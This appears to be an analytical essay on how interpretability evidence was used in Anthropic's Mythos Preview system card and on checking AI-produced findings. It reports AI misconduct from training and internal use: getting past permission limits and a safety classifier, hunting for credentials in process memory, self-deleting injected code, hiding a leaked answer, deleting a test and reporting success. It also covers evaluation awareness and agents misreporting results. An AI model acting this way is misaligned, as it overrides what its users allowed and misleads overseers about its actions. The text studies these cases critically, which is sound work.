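4. The pipeline filters the remaining clusters for notable or concerning behaviour, and people review the worst.

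Contrasting pairs are a better way to choose features than the label search that DeLeeuw and colleagues used. Suppose one text reads "I told her the refund had gone out, but it hadn't" and its partner reads "I told her the refund had gone out, and it had". A refund feature would be active on both, so only a feature that responds to the falsehood would separate them. However, Anthropic doesn't publish its pairs or report how well the chosen features separated them. It also added features that its researchers noticed in individual transcripts, and it doesn't report testing those on pairs.

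Without the third step, many flags would be about novels and news articles, because a feature for wrongdoing can also activate when wrongdoing is only the topic.

### How often an ordinary transcript raises a flag

A threshold at the 99th percentile sounds strict, but it applies to each feature separately. Suppose the list has 50 features, each flags 1% of ordinary transcripts, and the flags are independent. The chance that an ordinary transcript gets at least one flag is

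1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

So about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, and about 9% would get two or more. In a sample of 100,000 ordinary transcripts, someone would have to review roughly 39,500. Real features overlap, since "snooping" and "security bypass" probably respond to many of the same texts. With overlap, fewer transcripts get flagged, but a larger share of the flagged ones get several flags, so two suspicious labels on one transcript are weaker evidence than they seem.

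Longer transcripts are also more likely to be flagged, because the pipeline uses each feature's highest activity anywhere in the transcript. If a transcript were five times as long as those in the calibration set, and each part had an independent chance of crossing the threshold, each feature would flag it about 5% of the time, and at least one of the 50 would flag it 92% of the time. Anthropic doesn't describe the calibration set, so readers can't tell whether the calibration allowed for transcript length.

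The findings therefore depend mostly on the later steps. Anthropic doesn't report how many features were on the list, how many transcripts those features flagged, or how many flags were upheld on review. It presents a few episodes "out of many more" as case studies and as evidence that this sort of monitoring can be useful, a modest claim that the episodes support.

The published examples are much weaker evidence that the labels are accurate, because the pipeline selects for both a suspicious label and suspicious behaviour. Suppose the "strategic manipulation" feature responded to any thorough search through files. It would activate on thousands of routine searches, which the pipeline would discard. The pipeline would keep the one search in which the model was looking for its own grading criteria, and the label would seem to match the behaviour strikingly well.

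### Episodes from training

In that search, a real episode from the card, the model looked through its file system for anything to do with scoring and eventually found files that specified the grading criteria. In another episode, it had a task to do in a web browser and decided that its tools weren't enough, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands outside the browser. The "snooping/stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" features were active as it did so.

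In both cases a reviewer can see from the commands what the model did, so a somewhat inaccurate label would have done no harm.

The label matters more in an episode where the model had to delete files as part of a code change but, because of a bug in the training task, had no deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, which solved the task. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered emptying them. Anthropic worries that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction in a way that it "internally represents as morally wrong".

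Emptying a file that you can't delete is an ordinary workaround, and only the label suggests that it has any moral significance. Accepting the label means moving, in the chain of claims set out earlier, from "the feature is active on this transcript" to "the model represents wrongdoing here". To rule out other readings, researchers could check the feature on transcripts where a model openly uses a second-best method with the user's permission. If the feature were just as active there, "admitting a shortfall" might be a better label. The card reports no such test and no steering of this feature. The label was still a good enough reason to fix the bug, since the missing tool needed fixing anyway.

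For each of these features, the card also shows the top-activating texts and the words the feature promotes, so readers can do some checking themselves.

### Episodes from internal use

Other incidents happened while Anthropic's staff used early versions of the model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. In one, the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

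A feature for security risks and data leaks became more active as the search escalated, and one for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed reading the memory directly. Anthropic concludes that neither the features nor the activation verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong, although both suggested some awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary. This careful wording stays close to what the methods can show.

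In a second incident, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a script that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right. It then wrote the script without the dangerous setting, but left a place for it and a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, though the comment mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's texts, by contrast, described the task as legitimate and the decision to leave the setting to the user as "the right call". Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so is wrong.

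Anthropic also examined two cover-ups. In one, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to change, and found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with extra privileges. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards, and wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that this explanation is technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active, and the verbalizer's output described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

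The same behaviour could be a deliberate cover-up or an innocent cleanup, and the internal evidence is used here to tell which. It therefore matters how often the feature is active during innocent cleanups, which the system card doesn't report. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and the feature is active in 90% of deliberate cover-ups. Its activity then raises the chance of a cover-up to only 67% if it is also active in 45% of innocent cleanups, but to 95% if it is active in 5% of them.

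The evidence for the other cover-up depends much less on features. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted that value without disclosing the leak. It also deliberately widened its confidence interval, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active, but the written reasoning already shows that the model was trying not to look suspicious.

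Anthropic goes further in interpreting the model's statement that it had seen the answer by accident. Citing active features for rationalising theft and "just following orders", it suggests that the model regarded this statement as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic also says that the access was accidental, and a feature that responds to any explanation of why something wasn't one's fault would be just as active on a true explanation as on a false one.

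### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

The best-tested label in these episodes is "unsafe and risky code". Anthropic took the transcript about the credentials, steered the feature up or down at various strengths, and let the model continue. Steering in either direction reduced the model's searching for credentials.

With the feature turned down, the model didn't consider reading the program's memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. With the feature turned up, it more often called the task unsafe and declined to continue, at strengths well below those that made its output incoherent. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

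Anthropic explains this by proposing that the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and disapproval of it. On this account, strengthening the feature slightly evokes the idea, while strengthening it a lot triggers a refusal. To support this, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions, derived from stories about characters who feel them. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, so 0.13 corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions would typically be about 0.01. The overlap is therefore probably real, but it is small and adds only a little support for the explanation.

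The refusals are better evidence that the label is roughly right, since the model began to call the task unsafe when Anthropic turned up the "unsafe code" feature. The result from turning the feature down is less specific, because searching a program's memory takes an elaborate plan, and many kinds of disturbance might have made the model drop it. Anthropic steered along unrelated directions for comparison in its experiments on awareness of being tested, but it reports no such comparison here, and the main result comes from a single transcript.

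Even if the label is right, the feature's activity is a poor measure of danger, because it might precede either a risky action or a refusal. Other labels in the card are equally poor guides to effects on behavior. Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue under steering. Steering it toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" led to more destructive actions, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia led to fewer, apparently by making the model deliberate first.

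Anthropic also found that the effect of steering a given feature often changed during post-training, and it ran these analyses on early versions of the model. A label that passes a steering test on one version therefore needs another test on the released version.

### Reading meaning into inactive features

In another training episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model wrote nothing about grading, but on about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's texts referred to a grader, for example describing a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active, but the researchers found no active feature for awareness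 of a grader.

Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the SAE may be too small to have learned the relevant feature. This is plausible, since SAEs do miss features, and the model's instructions had mentioned that most of its reward would come from passing the tests. But the verbalizer's texts might reflect those instructions rather than anything the model was considering. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't test whether hidden awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

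Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic treats inactive features as evidence. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search that returned the answer to its task, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the search was a genuine accident. That may well be right, because the model was debugging something else at the time. But if the dictionary can lack a feature for awareness of a grader, it can also lack a feature that a deliberate search would activate. If researchers accept active features as support but attribute inactive ones to the SAE's limits, they can't use features to find out that they are wrong.

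### How often the model suspected a test

Two widely repeated figures from the card, 7.6% and 29%, come from the verbalizer. Anthropic had a language model test Mythos Preview in simulated scenarios and ran the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's replies. The researchers then graded whether the verbalizer's text suggested that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested, and the resulting percentage depends on what they counted.

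| Unit | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| A single turn by the model | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| A conversation as the model saw it | 28.7%, unspoken |
| A whole investigation, often with several conversations | more than half, unspoken |

Longer units have higher rates because a single sign of awareness is enough to count the whole unit. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Some of the investigations also ended with a "debrief" that discussed evaluation openly, which may have raised the last figure.

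As a control, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of real coding work and found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. So the verbalizer doesn't describe everything as a test, although Anthropic cautions that the false alarm rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake. A second method, which used a direction derived from contrasting prompts, gave noisy results that agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's.

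### From the findings to the headlines

The largest loss of qualifications happens within the card itself. According to the detailed findings, active features often indicate "some degree of awareness" that an action is unsafe or against the rules. According to the list of key findings, the model often "recognizes" such actions as transgressive. Anthropic makes the strongest claim in the opening account of the incidents, where it writes that features for concealment and manipulation indicate that early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's own text left this unclear.

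That statement covers three incidents, and one appears to be the script with the permission setting. In the detailed account of that incident, the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate, and Anthropic concluded that the features did not show a belief that it was wrong. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can knowingly hide something and think it justified. But the summary gives no indication that some of the internal evidence conflicted with its conclusion.

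Anthropic had reasons for the stronger wording. Its several methods often agreed, and for the leaked answer it also had the model's written reasoning. It was also describing worrying behaviour in its own product, where playing down the evidence might have been the worse mistake. Still, it took more care with "reckless", which, unlike "aware", has a footnote explaining that the word is shorthand for behaviour that appears to ignore safety constraints, and that it generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

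Press reports shortened the claims further. Transformer, an online publication about AI, presented the evidence about awareness as knowledge in its headline, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* is based on a public thread by an Anthropic researcher. Both articles mention that the worst examples came from early versions of the model. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) omits this, but it describes only what the model did and doesn't mention features.

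| Finding in the card | Later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A "guilt and shame" feature was active while the model emptied files. A bug had removed the deletion tool. | Transformer: the model did what "it perceived as shameful anyway", after the user forgot to provide the tool. | A label became a perception, and a bug became the user's mistake. |
| 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. | TechRadar: "hidden awareness" in 7.6% of interactions. | Turns became interactions, and "most" became all. |
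| 28.7% of conversations showed unspoken awareness, by a method Anthropic had not applied to earlier models. | Transformer: the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, and appears more aware than Opus 4.6. | The verbalizer's reading became a suspicion, next to a comparison that this figure can't support. |
| The final model is greatly improved, but the tendencies don't seem to have disappeared completely. | TechRadar: there is "no reason for concern" about the released version. | A partial reassurance became a complete one. |

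The researcher's thread was more careful than some of the coverage. In the thread, as TechRadar quotes it, the researcher correctly gave 7.6% as the share of turns with "signs" of awareness and warned that the "spookiest examples" came from early versions. But the first post stated as a finding that the model showed sophisticated and often unspoken strategic thinking. The last row of the table shows that claim creep can also make a result sound more reassuring.

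The labels appeared in policy advice within a month. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) compare the card with a list of warning signs their institute had drawn up for policymakers. They list the active features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, along with the cover-ups, under "Deception/Self-Preserving Behavior". They call these a "clear sign" that harmful acts and awareness of their impropriety can occur together. They also list the 29% figure as an indicator of scheming.

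This is the kind of claim creep in which the evidence stays the same but is put to a weightier use. The entry keeps the words "earlier versions" but omits the caveats about what an active feature shows. Nothing in the incidents suggests that the model was trying to preserve itself. Their main recommendations, such as releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use, hardly depend on features. The model's actions are enough to justify them, as is Anthropic's admission that its tests before internal release missed the worst behaviour.

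### What drove the restricted release

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking abilities. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use it if it were widely available. It therefore gave access to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic says its own safety policy didn't require the restriction. It didn't cite feature evidence as a reason, and both Axios and Transformer report the reason correctly.

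Evidence from the model's internals played a small role in the risk rating. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the card, rates the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating is based mainly on behavioural tests, monitored use inside the company, checks on the training data, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly.

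The main evidence from the model's internals comes from an experiment in which researchers suppressed directions associated with awareness of being tested. They wanted to see whether the model would behave worse when it was less likely to suspect a test. It cooperated somewhat more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The researchers derived the directions from contrasting prompts, used unrelated directions as a control, and measured behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on a feature label. Anthropic still gives it less weight than evidence from real use, and says it has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

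Anthropic also included a version of this experiment among roughly a dozen checks in a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely. The review found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic gave staff wide access. The most worrying incidents were discovered only later, during monitored use.

Feature flags probably had their most direct influence on training. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the flags had revealed, though it never used the features' activity as a training signal. An active feature could therefore lead to a change in training, but in the published process people read the worst transcripts, and they can confirm that a training task is faulty without trusting the feature's label.

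Neither the card nor the risk update attributes the restricted release or the risk rating to an unchecked dashboard label. The claim creep affected what readers were told about the model's awareness, but there is no sign that it changed the decision.

### Earlier and later reports

Anthropic had used a smaller version of the pipeline two months earlier. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also describes features chosen with contrasting pairs, monitoring of a fraction of the training transcripts, and filtering by Claude. The researchers checked that the SAE still worked on other versions of the model by confirming that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. That is a sensible check on the SAE, but it wouldn't reveal a change in a feature's effect on behaviour, which Anthropic later found in Mythos Preview.

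The internal evidence was more prominent in the risk assessment for that model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 lists among its main claims that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals. It cites interpretability investigations as one of four sources for this claim, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on this, and Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that they would have noticed such goals if these were active in many contexts. It did not expect them to catch goals that appear only in situations they hadn't studied.

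Anthropic estimates qualitatively how likely the search was to succeed and says where it would probably fail. The report gives no measured detection rate for the interpretability work, but it does give one for an automated behavioural audit, which caught 7 of 10 models with planted quirks.

In both risk reports, Anthropic also says, in almost the same words, that it is "further reassured" by the limited interpretability work on its recent models. When it repeated this for Mythos Preview, it warned in the same section that the jump in capabilities made experience with earlier models less informative.

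Some of the wording became firmer in later cards. In its summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware" that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. The summary omits the qualifiers "often" and "some degree of", which appeared in the Mythos Preview card's key findings. More thorough analyses could justify the change, but people who read only the summary see a claim about the model's awareness without those qualifiers.

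The risk rating has changed for other reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, raises the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

By November, test awareness was being measured more strictly. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator with interpretability tools that reviews each transcript, and a judge that scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires linking the internal signs of awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

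Under this rule, an active feature or a suggestive verbalizer text is no longer enough by itself. But the connection is still the judge's interpretation of a transcript. It doesn't show that the model would have chosen differently if it hadn't suspected a test, and cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Suppressing the awareness and rerunning the same transcripts, as Anthropic did with an early version of Mythos Preview, would test this more directly.

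## What happens when AI agents produce findings faster than people can check them

AI systems now write feature labels, sort flagged transcripts and investigate single transcripts with interpretability tools. Some work as research agents, which plan and run experiments and report findings with little human direction. Verifying a finding means running a check that could have shown it to be false, without reusing the data that suggested it. This usually takes a person's time, and faster agents don't increase how quickly people can do it.

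### The backlog as a queue

Suppose findings arrive at a rate of a per day and people can verify v per day. If B₀ findings are waiting at the start, the backlog after t days is

B(t) = B₀ + (a − v)t

so it grows by a − v each day whenever a is larger than v.

Kim and colleagues studied a dictionary of 16,384 features. If every feature in a dictionary of that size had a new automatic label, a team that verifies 20 labels a day would need 16,384 / 20 ≈ 819 working days, or more than three years, to check them all. If the developer also released a new model every year with a dictionary of the same size, about 66 new labels would arrive per working day. The backlog would then grow by about 46 labels a day, and the team would never verify more than about 30% of the labels.

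Nobody will ever cite most labels, so the problem is smaller than these figures suggest. A team can verify only the labels that somebody is about to cite, and then it has to keep up with the citations, however fast the software produces labels. Verifying fifty labels would take the team two and a half days. A large backlog is therefore harmless in itself, and the risk comes from how people behave when they have one.

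### What people do when they can't check everything

When people can't check every finding, they choose what to check by its label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest letting software label many features and having people analyse the ones with safety-relevant descriptions. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it relies on the labels to reveal which features matter. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 features matter for safety, and 60 of them are among the 300 with alarming labels. The team can check all 300 in 15 days, but it will never check the other 40 that matter, because their labels aren't alarming. The Secret Agenda experiments included a feature like this, labelled as representing articles and linking words in formal declarations, which made a model confess when the researchers amplified it.

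Barez and colleagues also propose that experts review a random share of the explanations, such as 5%, without knowing which ones were chosen at random. This gives features with dull labels a chance of being checked. For this dictionary, experts would review 819 features, which would take 41 working days. The sample would contain two of the 40 overlooked features on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. It would give a decent estimate of the labels' overall error rate, but it is a poor way to find a few dangerous features.

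A backlog may also leave only unchecked findings to cite. Suppose someone writing a risk assessment wants to know how the model handles medical advice, and a search turns up ten relevant features. The team has verified 300 alarming labels, but none of these ten. Checking what the ten features respond to would take half a day, so the backlog is a weak excuse for citing them unchecked. But the writer may not know the labels are unchecked, since a dashboard looks much the same before and after verification. Checking whether the features affect the model's advice would also take much longer than half a day.

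Reviewers under time pressure may also miss more faults and so approve more labels. A person who reviews 20 labels in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each. Keeping up with 66 a day would leave about seven minutes for each. Suppose 38 of every 100 labels have a fault, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, and reviewers never reject a good label. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the faults approves about 66 of every 100 labels, and 6% of those approved are faulty. A hurried reviewer who catches half of the faults approves 81, and 23% of those are faulty. Both sets of approved labels count as "verified", and the hurried reviewer appears more productive.

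Time pressure can lead people to dismiss findings or to accept them too easily. A software maintainer who receives too many reports may ignore them, because each false one wastes an afternoon. A reviewer short of time may approve a feature label, because approving it takes no effort and rejecting it requires an argument. Barez and colleagues add that automated results can look so rigorous and complete that researchers trust them too much.

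### A measured backlog in software security

Software security already has a backlog with published counts. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for flaws in software. The models find candidate flaws in open-source projects, and outside security firms then try to reproduce each one. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the totals for 22 May 2026: 23,019 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 1,900. By 2 November, according to the dashboard that Anthropic maintains, there were 37,966 candidates and the firms had reviewed 6,376. Over those 164 days,

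a = (37,966 − 23,019) / 164 ≈ 91 per day

v = (6,376 − 1,900) / 164 ≈ 27 per day

The number of candidates without an outside review grew by about 64 a day, from 21,119 to 31,590. If the models had stopped producing candidates in November, the firms would have needed over three years to catch up at the same pace. Some candidates skip this queue, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings straight to the people who maintain each project.

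Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the security firm VulnCheck's count of the entries.

| Status in the ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
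| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches on the same date, and VulnCheck, a persistent critic of the project, had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. A finding can be true even if its fix is slow. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed.

That rate may not hold for the rest. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It now lets maintainers choose to receive reports that no person has reviewed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl rejected 19 of the 34 published so far, confirmed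 six as low-severity flaws and had yet to decide on nine.

The two rates measure different things. The outside firms prioritize findings that look severe, and they count a bug as real even if the maintainer would never fix it. Curl is only one project, but applying the 94.2% to its reports would have been badly wrong. A team that verifies 300 alarming feature labels would make the same mistake if it applied its error rate to the 16,084 labels it had not opened.

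Findings can also lose value while they wait to be checked. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, which VulnCheck attributes to other people finding the same flaws first. Feature labels lose value because models change. Anthropic found that the effect of steering a feature often changed during post-training, so a check that takes a year may apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

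### How proof checkers help mathematicians

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Lean would not accept a proof that depended on such an error.

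People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose the problem is whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly covers only even numbers below 1,000. Lean will accept a correct proof of that version, although the original problem remains open. But reading a few lines takes far less time than reading a forty-page proof, so each mathematician can verify many more results. People still have to read the proofs in the other 400 or so manuscripts to check them.

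Some software flaws are almost as easy to confirm. Anthropic concentrated on memory corruption when it began looking for unknown flaws, because a crash or an automatic memory-checking tool can show that such a flaw exists. People still had to assess the findings, since a crash doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is.

### How reliable research agents are

Checking would matter less if research agents were nearly always right. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 tasks close to everyday interpretability work. In each task, the agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or real estate listings, and had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. The agent wrote its own test texts, measured which features were active on them, and submitted one feature.

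The researchers then tested each submitted feature on texts the agent had never seen, including near misses such as an English sentence about Portuguese. The activation score is

activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

AUROC is the chance that the feature is more active on a random text about the concept than on a random control text. On the scale used here, guessing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 100. For steering, another model rated how strongly the concept appeared in Gemma's answers, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the rating for steered answers minus the rating for unsteered answers or answers steered in a random direction, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the 4 points available.

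| | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by human experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

The best agents were almost as good as the experts at finding features that respond to a concept, but much worse at finding features that steer the model to express it. Part of the steering gap may come from how the researchers chose the expert features, since some were public presets that people had already picked for steering. The tested agents also have stronger successors now. The pattern still matters for safety evidence because a feature can respond to a concept without influencing the model's behaviour.

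AI agents sometimes draw conclusions that their own measurements contradict. Claude Opus 5 avoided this when it was looking for a feature about cats. It found one that was active on sentences about cats, tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", and correctly rejected it because it was active on those too and was detecting the letters "cat". But on the Portuguese task, the same model submitted a feature that it had measured as more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature about clinical symptoms. Its candidate had an activity of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. The measurements in the last two cases were sound, but a person who read only the written conclusions would have missed the problems.

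### Agents that may already know the answer

A common way to test a research agent is to see whether it can reproduce a published finding. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used this test with six published circuit analyses. One of the circuits lets a model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It consists mostly of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, proposed hypotheses about each component, tested them in experiments and revised them, using about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

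The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well. When the researchers asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the components by number and explained what they did. It had learned the published answer in training. This hadn't been apparent from its investigation, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and even made mistakes.

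To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy dropped sharply once the noise level α passed 0.7. Noise would not affect an agent that was only reciting from memory, so this one did use the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still interpret the noisy evidence or because it relied on memory for what the noise obscured.

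The published answers also had problems. One paper described an attention head as attending to the previous word, but on 150 new texts, the head attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with this description would have lost marks.

The risk for a safety team is that an agent reports what anyone who had read the literature would expect. Suppose an agent that has read many papers about deception features is asked to find out what a feature in a new model does. If it reports a "deception" feature, the team can't tell from the report how much of that finding came from the experiments and how much from the papers. A good record on well-known circuits doesn't settle this, because remembering published results helps most on those circuits.

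### What could serve as a proof checker

A proof checker is useful because it takes little compute, doesn't rely on the author's honesty or judgment, and rejects invalid proofs. No interpretability method is as strong, but several have some of these properties.

Haklay and colleagues propose one that needs no human answer key. If an agent claims that two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's output. They make two such swaps, one for the weights that determine where a head looks and one for the weights that determine what it copies. The distance between two heads is the average change in the model's next-word probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest, which the silhouette score measures:

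s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. On the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The test can therefore reject a bad grouping but not a bad description, because two heads could be interchangeable while the agent is wrong about what both of them do.

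Anthropic's CHIVE instead investigates surprising behaviour by testing claims about how prompt edits change a model's responses (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026, *Would This Change Your Answer?*). The system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a model looks for anything unexpected. An agent then tests between 5 and 15 prompt edits for each surprise. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, and the agent concluded that the parameter names had misled Gemma. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which anyone can check by running the model again.

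CHIVE has produced thousands of these investigations, far more than people could read carefully. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support each explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues still expect many explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured outcomes instead. This is probably the most useful idea here for dealing with a backlog, because a computer can repeat a measurement, such as whether renaming the parameters cut the error rate, while a person may need to judge an agent's written conclusion.

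CHIVE's experiments are limited to testing claims about behaviour, and the full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), excludes explanations of the model's internal computation. However, many claims about a model's inner state imply something about its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a system card that describes a model as having viewed a permissions bypass as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, which an experiment could test. They advise treating causal claims as merely suggestive when they are based on tools that read activations, and note that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

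| Check | What it can show to be false | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | The reported numbers | Whether the numbers support the conclusion |
| Swapping weights | A claim that two components do the same job | What that job is |
| Editing the prompt | A prediction about behaviour | What happened inside the model |
| New texts with near misses | A claim about when a feature is active | Whether the texts cover the concept |
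| Steering, with random directions as a control | A claim that a feature has a specific effect | Whether the effect fits the label |

All of these methods test a prediction that somebody has derived from a claim, just as Lean tests a formal version of a problem. In mathematics, experts can usually agree on whether the formal version is right. Researchers have no agreed way to turn "the model was trying to deceive" into a list of measurements, so computers can do much less of the checking than they can in mathematics. They can do the most for narrow claims, such as which texts activate a feature, and the least for claims about intentions, which matter most in a risk assessment.

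### Letting AI check AI

Having AI agents do the reviewing can also reduce the backlog. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Some agents reported that they had disabled a component and measured the effect, but their code had not done so.

Tan and others then built a reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe. It receives a research plan, a report, the code and the data, and works through a yes-or-no checklist in three parts:

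- Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a fresh attempt produce the same results? The agent that repeats the work can't see the original report, so it can't copy the numbers.
- Generalisability: do the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task?

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Three human experts went through the same checklists. The agent agreed with them more than 80% of the time and found 67 of the 87 problems they found. It also reported 51 problems that they missed. When the agent could read the documents but couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it marked too many items as failed.

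Some of the problems were serious. One research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis even though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task. Another calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples without disclosing it, which MechEvalAgent detected because its own run on the full data gave 0.72 instead of 0.66. A human expert found that a report had presented a figure from only one part of a task as an average over the whole task, an error MechEvalAgent had missed.

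The experts took 2.2 hours per evaluation on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for research by people. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for agents' research and about an hour for people's. A person could therefore review three or four pieces of research in a day. Ten copies of MechEvalAgent could review more than 50 pieces of agents' research in the same time, even running every evaluation three times, as the researchers did.

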